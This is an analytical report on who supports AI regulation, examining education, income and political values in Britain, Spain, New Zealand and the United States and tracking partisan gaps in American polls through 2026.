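| Characteristic | Jobs and welfare policy | AI regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Graduates 0.16 standard deviations keener on social investment and 0.10 less keen on compensation and protection | Graduates 0.10 standard deviations keener than people with secondary schooling and 0.41 keener than people with less |
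| Income | Richest 0.72 standard deviations keener than poorest on social investment and 1.13 less keen on compensation and protection | High earners 0.38 standard deviations keener than low earners |
| Occupation | Middle class gives 1–4 more points out of 100 to childcare and higher education | No gap after adjusting for education and income |
| All three combined | No comparable figure | Elites' preference for safety 8.5 points weaker and for government 8.6 points stronger |

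Support for AI regulation rises with education and income, as support for social investment does. If people thought of AI regulation mainly as a way to protect jobs, support should fall as education and income rise. The gap between graduates and others is small in both cases. The income gap looks much smaller for AI regulation than for social investment, but Lundgren and Tallberg compared broad income bands rather than the highest and lowest incomes.

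Elites could be more interested in innovation for the same reason that the middle class is interested in social investment. Häusermann and colleagues attributed the middle class's interest mainly to optimism about future employment, and people who expect to do well in a changing economy have a reason to want the change to continue. In the seven-country survey, people who saw AI as an opportunity put less weight on safety than those who saw it as a risk, but Lundgren and Tallberg do not report whether this difference in outlook explains the gap between elites and others.

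To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about both subjects. If one survey finds that 60% of graduates put training first, and another finds that 60% put innovation first, anywhere from 20% to 60% of graduates could hold both views. An overlap near 60% would mean there was a recognisable camp of graduates with a shared outlook, which a party could try to represent, while an overlap near 20% would mean there were two mostly separate groups of graduates.

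In Haslberger and colleagues' British experiment, graduates and non-graduates who had not used ChatGPT differed over training and benefits but not over limits on AI. This suggests that the two issues divide people differently, but the finding comes from about 500 people, and the question about limits covered uses of AI, not frontier models. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed local policymakers on both issues. Among them, 76% supported retraining, 72% supported AI safety rules and 58% opposed a basic income. Officials are not typical of the public, though, and these percentages don't show whether the same officials supported both retraining and safety rules.

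Only a survey that asks a cross-section of the public about both social investment and frontier rules could show whether the two issues divide people along the same lines. Differences in the size of the gaps don't prove that the divides are separate, because the surveys cover different countries and years and use different scales. The Center for the Governance of AI's *What does the public think about AI* describes the whole field of research as fragmented.

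The existing evidence counts against the idea that AI regulation divides people as a typical welfare issue would. Support doesn't rise as income falls, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on the economic left and right were about equally convinced that AI needs rules. They had expected the left to be clearly keener on government writing those rules rather than companies, but found only modest differences. Their questions about ideology covered income equality, public ownership and responsibility for welfare, but not the values that separate libertarians from authoritarians.

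## Do libertarian and authoritarian values divide people over AI regulation?

In Britain, authoritarians are much more supportive of police use of facial recognition than libertarians are, but large majorities of both groups want laws on AI. Studies in Spain and the United States suggest that support for rules depends more on how far people think the state should intervene in the economy than on these values. None of the questions were about frontier models specifically, and some are poor measures of support for regulation.

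### How the British survey measures values

Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in *BSA 42*, the British Social Attitudes report of July 2025. They surveyed members of a panel run by the research organisation NatCen, all of whom had responded to the statements that make up BSA's economic and libertarian-authoritarian scales.

Averaging a person's answers into a single score only makes sense if the answers tend to go together. Researchers check this with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha. It normally lies between 0 and 1, and it rises with the number of statements (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

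alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

NatCen's *Technical details* (2025) gives an alpha of 0.83 for the five economic statements and 0.79 for the six libertarian-authoritarian ones. These figures imply average correlations between pairs of statements of about 0.49 and 0.39. People who want stiffer sentences for criminals are therefore more likely than others to want films censored, but plenty of people want only one of the two.

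These figures may make the scales look better than they are, because all the statements on each scale point the same way. Agreeing with an economic statement always makes a person's score more left-wing, and agreeing with one of the others always makes it more authoritarian. Agreement bias can therefore make people look like left-wing authoritarians, and it also raises the correlations.

Sippy and colleagues compared the most libertarian third of respondents with the most authoritarian third, and the most left-wing third with the most right-wing third, with about 1,080 people in each group. Leaving out the middle third makes the differences look wider than they are across the whole public. The labels are also relative, since an "authoritarian" is anyone in the most authoritarian third, however mild their views.

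### Police cameras and driverless cars

Respondents rated how beneficial and how worrying they found eight uses of AI. Sippy and colleagues subtracted each person's concern score from their benefit score to get a net benefit between −3 and +3.

| Use of AI | Libertarian | Authoritarian | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
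| Assessing whether someone will repay a loan | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Large language models | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Detecting cancer risk from scans | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Robotic care assistants | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Driverless cars | −0.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Authoritarians are more positive than libertarians about facial recognition, where the gap between them is widest, although both groups think its benefits outweigh their concerns. Authoritarians are also more positive about using AI to decide who gets welfare, but more negative about driverless cars and robotic carers. Their support therefore depends on how AI is used, and it seems strongest when an institution uses it to check up on people.

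The two groups rate cancer detection the same, although Sippy and colleagues count it as a public-sector use. This doesn't quite fit their suggestion that public-sector uses may be more divisive than consumer products. Unlike facial recognition, which may lead to the arrest of the person it identifies, cancer detection helps the patient.

The economic divide between left and right is more uniform. People on the right are more positive than people on the left about every use except driverless cars, where the two groups do not differ. For facial recognition and welfare decisions, the left-right gaps are about as wide as the libertarian-authoritarian ones.

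A regression can estimate the effect of each scale separately by holding constant the other scale, age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills. For facial recognition, each extra point on the libertarian-authoritarian scale was associated with a net benefit 0.52 higher, compared with 0.18 for each point to the right on the economic scale. For welfare decisions, the figures were much closer, at 0.40 and 0.32. Values and demographics together explained 16% of the variation in views on facial recognition, 9% for welfare decisions and 5% or less for everything else.

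The reasons people gave fit their values. Among libertarians, 61% worried that facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 47% of authoritarians, and 25% worried that it would discriminate, compared with 9%. Libertarians were also more negative about using AI for welfare decisions, even though they were slightly more likely than authoritarians to say it would speed them up (55% against 52%).

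Worries about job losses divide the economic left from the right more than they divide libertarians from authoritarians. The survey offered job losses as a possible concern for every use of AI except cancer detection. For all seven of those uses, people on the left were more worried about job losses than people on the right, by 9 to 18 points. The gap was widest for robotic carers, at 62% against 44%. Libertarians and authoritarians differed by no more than 7 points, and neither group was consistently more worried. If jobs came to dominate the argument over AI, people would probably divide more as they do over welfare than as they do over cultural issues.

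Other research also links authoritarian values to approval of surveillance. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of attitudes to ChatGPT, reviews earlier work by Asbrock and colleagues. In that work, people who value social order, tradition and deference to authority were much more favourable to AI surveillance than others, but had mixed feelings about AI in general.

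### Smaller gaps over laws

To find out people's views on regulation, the British survey asked what would make them more comfortable with AI technologies being used. They could choose as many of eight measures as they liked, and Sippy and colleagues broke down the answers for two of these measures by political values.

| Would make people more comfortable | Libertarian | Authoritarian | Left | Right |
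|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses and guide all of them | 77% | 67% | 76% | 70% |
| Assurance that a government regulator has found the AI acceptable | 58% | 54% | 58% | 55% |

Overall, 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% in the previous survey, published in 2023. Libertarians were 10 percentage points more likely to choose them than authoritarians, and people on the left were 6 points more likely than people on the right. Even among the most authoritarian third of the country, two in three people wanted laws on AI.

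The value gap over laws remained when Sippy and colleagues adjusted for education, income, age, ethnicity, digital skills and position on the economic scale, so education does not fully explain it. Authoritarian values made no difference to whether people wanted a regulator's assurance, but people on the right were slightly less likely to choose either measure.

Sippy and colleagues conclude that income and digital skills matter more than political values, but whether this is right depends on how large a difference in values one considers. According to the regression, if someone has a 72% chance of choosing laws, moving one point in the authoritarian direction would lower that chance to about 68%. Moving two points, from disagreeing with all six statements to agreeing with all of them, would lower it to about 63%. Having a household income above £1,500 a month instead of below it would raise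 the chance from 72% to about 81%. This income gap therefore matters about as much as the two-point difference in values, though neither matters a great deal.

### Comfort is not the same as support

People who did not choose laws in the survey may have very different views on regulation. A retired police officer who is already happy with facial recognition has no reason to say that a law would make him more comfortable with it, and he may not care about regulation. His neighbour, who thinks AI should never make decisions about people, may not choose laws either, because nothing would make her comfortable, but she may want the strictest rules possible.

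This could explain part of the gap between libertarians and authoritarians. Authoritarians worry less about some prominent uses of AI, so they need less reassurance. The option also mentioned laws prohibiting certain uses, which could put off people who approve of a police tool and expected the police to lose it.

Libertarians may also simply select more survey options in general. They were more likely than authoritarians to name speed as a benefit for seven of the eight uses, and more likely to name discrimination as a concern for five of the seven uses where the survey offered it. Sippy and colleagues break down only two of the eight comfort measures by political values, so it isn't possible to check whether libertarians also chose more of the other six.

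Large language models were one of the eight uses, but the questions did not cover especially powerful models, tests before release or the ability to shut a system down. Someone who wants the right to appeal a computer's decision about her benefits may have no view on whether a company should need a licence to train a larger model.

### The role of the state in Spain

A Spanish survey used a plainer question about regulation. The survey firm Netquest questioned 1,269 adults online in April 2025, and *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) analyses their answers. On a scale from 0 (totally opposed) to 10 (totally in favour), respondents rated their support for regulating the development and use of AI to prevent social, economic and ethical risks. The average was 6.9, and almost a third chose 10.

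The researchers measured economic views in two ways. They asked people to place themselves between left and right, and they built what they call a market-state index from support for three policies:

- more government responsibility for providing everyone with a livelihood
- laws to limit climate change, even at the cost of economic growth
- regulation of rents.

The market-state index was by far the strongest predictor of support for AI regulation in a regression that also included trust in institutions, demographics and other political attitudes. Its coefficient of 0.160 was 13 times its standard error. No other predictor had a ratio much above three.

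The size of the effect is less clear. Miranda Olivares and colleagues describe the index as an average that runs from 0 to 10. If so, the most pro-state respondents would score 1.6 points higher on AI regulation than the most pro-market ones. But the standard error is too small for an index with that range. It fits much better if the researchers added up the three answers, for a range of 0 to 30. The difference between the two extremes would then be 4.8 points, almost half of the AI scale.

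Before any adjustment, people in Spain who called themselves right-wing were less supportive of AI regulation than those who called themselves left-wing. There was no significant difference once the researchers adjusted for the market-state index. This suggests that a left-winger and a right-winger who feel the same about rents, livelihoods and climate laws will probably also feel much the same about AI rules.

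The format of the survey probably exaggerates the link. The AI question and the three policies in the index shared the same introduction and the same 0–10 scale, so people who tend to give high numbers would score highly on all four. All four are also about whether the government should do more about a problem, and a respondent who generally thinks it should can answer the AI question without having thought about AI. This is still politically useful to know, because many voters will judge a new law the same way, but it makes the index a less impressive predictor than it first appears.

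### Authoritarian government and valuing order

Miranda Olivares and colleagues expected authoritarians to support AI regulation more, but found slight evidence of the opposite. In the main regression, the most authoritarian respondents scored about 0.7 points lower on the 11-point AI scale than the least authoritarian. In a second model, which sorted people into opponents, neutrals and supporters of regulation, authoritarianism made no significant difference.

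They say this contradicts the British research, which they cite as showing that authoritarians prefer more regulation. But the British tables show that authoritarians were less likely than libertarians to choose laws. The mistake may come from treating approval of police facial recognition as approval of rules. A law that limits police use of the cameras is regulation, and the people who like the cameras most have the most reason to oppose it. The Spanish and British results therefore point in the same direction, if only weakly.

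The British and Spanish measures are not quite equivalent, however. The British scale covers attitudes to obedience, punishment and tradition, while the Spanish question was whether an authoritarian government may sometimes be preferable to a democratic one. Someone who wants children to respect their teachers and burglars to serve longer sentences would count as authoritarian on the British scale, but may oppose dictatorship and so not qualify on the Spanish question. The reverse is true of someone who would accept a dictatorship but wants drugs legalised and films uncensored.

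People who would accept an authoritarian government might also be less keen on AI regulation because, in Spain, it comes from elected governments and the European Union (EU). People who have little faith in democracy may not expect much from rules made this way.

People who trusted the European Parliament or felt that the EU shared their values were more supportive of regulating AI than people with otherwise similar views, while trust in the Spanish parliament made no difference. Views on European integration have become increasingly tied to views on immigration, so this is one way AI regulation could come to divide people along cultural lines. But there is little sign of this yet, because people who thought European unification had gone too far were no less supportive of AI regulation than people who otherwise held similar views.

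### American values in 2021

In May 2021, well before ChatGPT was released, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 American adults for *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023). They asked separately whether people supported the use of AI, whether it should be carefully managed and whether the government should regulate it.

To explain the answers, the study measured four values: individualism, egalitarianism, a general dislike of risk, and scepticism about technology. Individualists think people should look after themselves without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups defined by race, gender, wealth or power.

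Individualism and egalitarianism do not correspond exactly to the economic and cultural dimensions that European researchers use. Individualism resembles the market end of the economic dimension because it concerns how much the government should do. Egalitarianism spans both dimensions, since equality of wealth is an economic question and equality of race or gender is usually a cultural one.

Including the four values raised the share of variation in support for government regulation that the statistical model accounted for from 8% to 20%. Distrust of technology and dislike of risk contributed to this improvement, so not all of it is political. Still, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that support for governing AI is related more to broad preferences about regulation, such as individualism and political orientation, than to what people expect to gain from the technology. Removing these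 expected benefits from the model lowered the figure only from 20% to 19%.

In 2021, conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about the use of AI but less supportive of having the government regulate it. This suggests that support for regulation depends on more than worry about AI, since conservatives seem to have disliked government regulation more than they disliked AI.

American conservatives were less supportive of AI in general but more supportive of autonomous weapons and of AI that predicts where crimes will occur. This resembles the British pattern, though conservatives are not necessarily authoritarian.

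Egalitarians tend to be wary of new technologies, yet surprisingly they were more supportive of AI than other people. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that they may have hoped automated systems would be fairer than human hierarchies. In Britain a few years later, people on the left were more worried than people on the right about discrimination by AI. The surveys measured different things in different countries, but five years of publicity about biased algorithms and mass layoffs could easily have changed American egalitarians' minds too. The 2021 results are better evidence that values can shape opinion on AI than of which groups support it today.

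### Personality in New Zealand

The largest study of who wants AI regulated comes from New Zealand. *New Zealanders respond to strict regulation of artificial intelligence* summarises the study, in which about 48,000 people said how far they supported "strict regulation limiting the development and use" of AI. They answered in 2018 and 2019 as part of a long-running panel study of attitudes and values.

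A study covered in RNZ's *Study suggests disadvantaged most want AI safeguards imposed* (2023) looked at personality instead of political values. Support for strict regulation was higher among people who were agreeable, anxious or modest, and lower among people who were open to new experiences. Women, older people, religious people and people in deprived or rural areas were also more supportive, while education made no significant difference.

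All of these effects were small. Personality accounted for 1.6% of the variation in New Zealanders' support for AI regulation. Adding demographics such as age, religion and neighbourhood raised this to just over 5%, so even together these traits poorly predict whether someone wants AI regulated.

In New Zealand, older, religious and rural people who are less open to new experiences were slightly keener on regulating AI. One would expect such people to lean authoritarian, yet authoritarians in Britain were slightly less keen on regulation.

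The difference may come from what the two questions covered. The British question was about laws that would make people comfortable with AI use, while the New Zealand question was about limiting the technology. Someone who dislikes rapid change may want less AI without thinking that legal safeguards would make it acceptable. The study can't confirm this, because it did not report results for authoritarian values, and much else differs between the two countries and dates.

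### Which dimension matters more?

The evidence favours the economic dimension over the libertarian-authoritarian one, mostly because of views on state intervention in markets. People who want more intervention are more likely to want the state to regulate AI. This link holds up better than any link with the labels "left" and "right". Lundgren and Tallberg found no strong effect of left-right ideology in seven countries.

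Britain looks like an exception, since the gap over laws is wider between libertarians and authoritarians than between left and right. This may be because only one of the five statements in the British economic scale concerns what the government should do. The other four are complaints about big business, management, the distribution of wealth and unequal treatment by the law. A voter can believe that management always cheats workers and still doubt that civil servants would regulate software well. The economic gap might have been wider if the scale had asked about rents and climate laws, as the Spanish index did.

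Libertarian and authoritarian values are likely to divide people more over some AI laws than others. A ban on live facial recognition by the police would probably divide them because it puts personal freedom ahead of order. A requirement to test frontier models before release would not obviously do so, since authoritarians may see it as a way to prevent disorder and libertarians may see it as a check on powerful companies. A legislature that put both measures into one bill would risk losing authoritarian support for the testing requirement.

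If the New Zealand result reflects a dislike of rapid change, limits on AI development might appeal more to authoritarians, and safeguards on its use more to libertarians. A politician trying to turn either group against AI regulation as a whole would then have to attack some rules that the group liked.

NatCen could test this cheaply because its panel members have already responded to the value statements. It would only need to ask them whether they support or oppose pre-release tests, shutdown requirements and limits on building more powerful models.

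## Has a party divide over AI opened in the United States?

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, but by 2026 the reverse was true. Democrats are also more supportive of regulation, although the gap in support has barely changed since early 2025. The party gap depends heavily on the question. It is 6 or 7 points when pollsters ask whether safety should come before innovation, and about 60 points when they ask whether Donald Trump is handling AI well.

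### How Democrats became the more worried party

Pew Research Center has asked Americans every year since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned, as reported in Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Independents who lean towards a party count as its supporters.

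| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone | More worried party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | 37% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | 38% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | 52% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | 51% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | Level |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | 52% | Democrats, by 7 |

Between 2021 and 2023, as ChatGPT made AI famous, concern rose by about 15 points in both parties and the gap between them stayed the same. Since then, the national figure has stayed between 50% and 52%, while the parties have moved in opposite directions. The national average doesn't show this change, as in the example of the two countries with 70% support for an AI law.

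Republicans' concern about AI fell by 9 points from 2023 to 2025, while Democrats' rose by 5. Over the following year, Republicans' concern hardly changed and Democrats' rose by another 5 points. Republicans' concern had started to fall by 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, so Trump's return to office can't explain all of the decline.

The 2026 survey reached 3,488 adults, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). If about 1,600 of them sided with each party, the margin of error on the party gap is about 3.5 points, and probably 4 or 5 after weighting. So the 7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true gap could be as low as 2 or 3 points.

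The gap is also only half as wide as it was in 2021, before most Americans had heard of chatbots, so polarisation has fallen if it just means the distance between the parties. The direction of the gap matters more than its size. In O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' 2021 survey, conservatives' unease about AI inclined them towards regulating it, while their dislike of government regulation inclined them against it. Now the party that usually favours regulating business also worries more about AI.

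Most of the change came from the ideological extremes. Pew Research Center found that concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026 among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among moderates in either party. Strong partisans tend to follow politics closely, so they would be the first to notice if their side had taken a position on AI. But Pew compares whoever identified with each party in a given year, so some of the change could come from people switching parties.

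### Worries about jobs and extinction

The reversal that Pew found over job losses came from Democrats. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose by 17 points, while Republicans' answers hardly changed. Among under-30s, who lean Democratic, the share rose less, from 61% to 73%, so age probably explains only part of the Democrats' shift.

Worry about human extinction follows the same pattern. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. The October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos found a similar gap with a stricter question. In that poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human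 extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

These gaps are new. The Polarization Research Lab (2024), a group at three American universities, analysed 2,919 interviews from March 2024 and found that Republicans were slightly more worried than Democrats about how AI would affect privacy, national security and elections.

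Republicans are still at least as worried as Democrats about deception in politics. In a poll of voters in Connecticut, New York and New Jersey taken after the November 2026 midterms, more than 75% of Republicans were concerned about misleading AI-generated political content, compared with 69% of Democrats (WSHU, *Poll finds voters concerned about AI-altered political content*, 2026).

Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats, but they also care about controlling it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Yet similar shares of both parties wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, to protecting workers and to promoting innovation. They differed over the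 environment, which mattered more to Democrats, and competition with China, which mattered more to Republicans.

### Do Democrats and Republicans use AI differently?

Party gaps in worry about AI could simply reflect the jobs people have. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) tested whether jobs explain the party gap in AI use at work, using data from the Gallup Workforce Panel, a regular survey of American workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs.

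Democrats use AI more than Republicans, but the gap becomes statistically insignificant when Bloom and Makridis compare people with the same level of education. When they also compare people in the same occupation and industry, Republicans use AI slightly more. The overall gap exists because more Democrats are graduates in office jobs where AI is useful and employers encourage it. So there is no sign yet that people use or refuse AI to show party loyalty, as some Americans have done with electric cars.

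The pattern is different for expectations about job loss. Through 2025, there was no statistically significant difference between the shares of Democrats and Republicans in the panel who thought they might lose their jobs to AI. By early 2026, a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared, and education and occupation did not account for it. Bloom and Makridis suggest that the parties' beliefs may be starting to diverge more than their circumstances. The gap is small and recent, and could disappear within another quarter or two, but it appeared in the same period as the change in direction in the results of Pew's national question on jobs.

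The gap between the parties is much wider when surveys ask about worry rather than likelihood. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. Some of that 18-point gap must come from differences in occupation, which Annenberg did not adjust for. People also find it easier to say they are worried than to put a high probability on being laid off.

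### Support for regulation

In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues write that they had expected a party divide because Republicans usually dislike regulation of business. They conclude that the parties are "of one mind", partly because party had no significant effect on support for regulation after they adjusted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology.

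Adjusting for ideology removes much of what people mean by a party divide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of liberals and 50% of conservatives in each party want strict regulation, and that Democrats are 80% liberal and Republicans 80% conservative. Then 66% of Democrats want strict regulation (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%) and 54% of Republicans do (0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 50%). These are exactly the figures in the poll, but party has no effect once ideology is held constant.

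The adjusted result still suggests that in 2025 people weren't taking their view of AI rules from their party label, since a conservative Democrat and a conservative Republican would have answered much alike. But a Republican senator has to answer to actual Republican voters, who are mostly conservative and were 12 points less keen on strict regulation than Democrats. Most people finish their schooling before they settle into a job, so when Bloom and Makridis adjust for education, they remove a plausible non-political cause of the party gap in AI use. The disappearance of that gap is therefore more informative than the adjusted result on regulation.

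A year later the gap was about the same. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) surveyed 2,840 registered voters matched to official voter files. It found that 65% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents wanted "significant" regulation of AI. Pharmaceuticals was the only other industry in the survey that a majority of Republicans wanted to regulate. Support for significant AI regulation was higher among people who had voted in primaries, where parties choose their candidates, than among other voters. It reached 71% among primary voters, so campaigning against AI rules may be politically risky.

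The gap roughly doubles when pollsters ask whether the government has done too little.

| Poll | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, May 2026 | Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Verasight, April 2026 | AI needs significant regulation | 65% | 54% | 11 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
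| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | 26 |

Republicans gave almost the same answer to the last three questions, so the difference comes from Democrats. Some Democrats who want only moderate regulation presumably think there is almost none now, so they say the government has done too little. People can also use the question to judge those in charge. A Democrat who has never thought about AI rules can guess that the Trump administration hasn't done enough, while a Republican who wants stricter rules has to criticise her own side to say the government has done too little.

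Opinion in Georgia, a competitive state, looks similar. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports an October telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters, in which 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

In the Fox News poll in the table, of 1,002 registered voters, the parties largely agreed on protecting the public but disagreed on working with other countries. The party gap on protecting the public was 6 points, far smaller than the 22-point gap between voters under 30 and those aged 65 and over. But six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. An international agreement on frontier models would therefore start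 with a party gap of about 20 points, even if both sides liked its requirements.

Competition with China probably makes the party divide harder to close. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were split over whether that danger justified slowing down and risking falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially likely to give high priority to keeping America's lead.

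### Trust follows the party in power

Republicans are less keen on AI regulation than Democrats, but they have more trust in the United States to carry it out. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 3,605 adults from March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office. In it, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. About a third of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Most people in both parties distrusted China.

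People probably judge a regulator by who controls it. If trust depended on their views of AI or regulation, Democrats should have trusted the U.S. government more than Republicans did, since they want it to do more. A president appoints the heads of most federal agencies, so a Democrat asked about "the U.S." in 2025 will probably think of the Trump administration. One survey under one president can't settle this, and Pew would need to repeat the question under a Democratic president. But the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 result also fits this explanation, because Republicans were keener than Democrats on the testing that Trump's government was already doing.

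This matters for the design of a safety law because an agency under the president's close control could lose the trust of half the country each time the presidency changes party, even if its tests stay the same.

Party gaps are widest on questions that name Trump. In the ABC News poll, 80% of "MAGA" Republicans, those who identify with Trump's movement, approved of his handling of AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. MAGA Republicans make up about six in ten Republicans, so overall approval in the party was about 68%. Among Democrats, 92% disapproved, so the gap in approval between the parties was around 60 points.

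However, many Republicans seem to hold this view loosely. *Trump and AI* reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September 2026 that offered "not sure" as an answer. Only 40% of Republicans approved of Trump's AI policy, and 42% were unsure. Much of the approval in the other poll may be general goodwill towards Trump from people who don't know what his policy is.

Nor have voters decided which party is better on AI, though Democrats may have gained a little ground.

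| Poll in 2026 | Trust Republicans more | Trust Democrats more | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, September | 42% | 40% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, September | 21% | 23% | 39% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | 19% | 26% | 49% |

The Republicans' 2-point lead in the first poll is within the margin of error, although *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) emphasises it because AI was the only issue in the poll on which they led. The other two polls also suggest that many people who picked a party in the first would have said "neither" if given the option. In the Los Angeles Times account of the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI.

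The ABC News poll found the parties roughly level in April, so its October figures show a small shift towards Democrats. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gave them a significant advantage in September. In the Associated Press's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026), the Democratic strategist Rob Flaherty says that voters did not know whom to trust at the start of the campaign and that his party now leads. He has an interest in thinking so, because he co-founded a group that spent $6.5 million on candidates who wanted more regulation. The answer "neither" leads Democrats by much more than Democrats lead Republicans.

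### Opinion of AI companies

Republicans' opinion of AI companies has improved relative to Democrats'. The Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of the hundred most visible brands in America. In 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the difference was 12 points, according to The Washington Times (2026), and the gaps for companies such as Nvidia and Meta had also widened in the same direction.

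The article exaggerates when it describes Democrats as having almost no favourable view of such companies. In the same poll, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, not far below the 44% of Republicans.

Anthropic had a gap of only 1 point in 2026, the first year the poll included it. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. That dispute may have lost Anthropic the goodwill that Republicans showed its competitors, or won it some among Democrats. Without an earlier score, it's impossible to tell which, and many respondents may have known little about the company. If the dispute explains the small gap, Americans can judge AI companies individually, based on each company's relationship with the president.

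Democrats dislike the AI companies but still tend to hold them responsible for safety. When Verasight asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, the companies that develop it were the most common answer in both parties, chosen by 41% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans. Only a third of Democrats chose the government, even though about two-thirds wanted it to regulate AI significantly. The two answers are compatible, because the government can regulate companies that remain primarily responsible for safety.

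### Did the gap widen in the autumn of 2026?

Polls from September to December 2026 show wide party gaps, but most of the questions were new and so can't show a trend. In September, for example, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". Comparing this 24-point gap with Pew's 7-point gap is of little use because the two questions are so different.

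The next table pairs each later figure with the closest earlier one. Pew, YouGov and Axios Harris repeated their own questions, while the other three rows compare similar questions asked by different pollsters.

| Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | Republicans +13 (2023) | Democrats +7 (June 2026) | Both |
| AI will mean fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | Republicans +12 (2024) | Democrats +7 (June 2026) | Democrats |
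| Concerned that AI could end humanity (YouGov) | Conservatives +3 (2023) | Liberals +17 (2026) | Liberals |
| Safety or public protection before innovation (Balara; *Trump and AI*) | Democrats +6 (May 2026) | Democrats +7 (September 2026) | Neither |
| Strict or significant regulation (Eichen and colleagues; Verasight) | Democrats +12 (April 2025) | Democrats +11 (April 2026) | Neither |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center; The Pulse of NH) | Democrats +24 (early 2026) | Democrats +26 (October 2026) | Neither clearly |
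| Reputation of OpenAI (The Washington Times) | Republicans +1 (2024) | Republicans +12 (2026) | Unclear |

Republicans and Democrats have moved apart in how they feel about AI and the companies that make it, but hardly at all in what they want done about it. Republicans have become less worried about AI but no less willing to regulate it. Rasmussen Reports found that the share of all likely voters who want the government to regulate AI rose slightly, from 61% in March 2026 to 64% in September.

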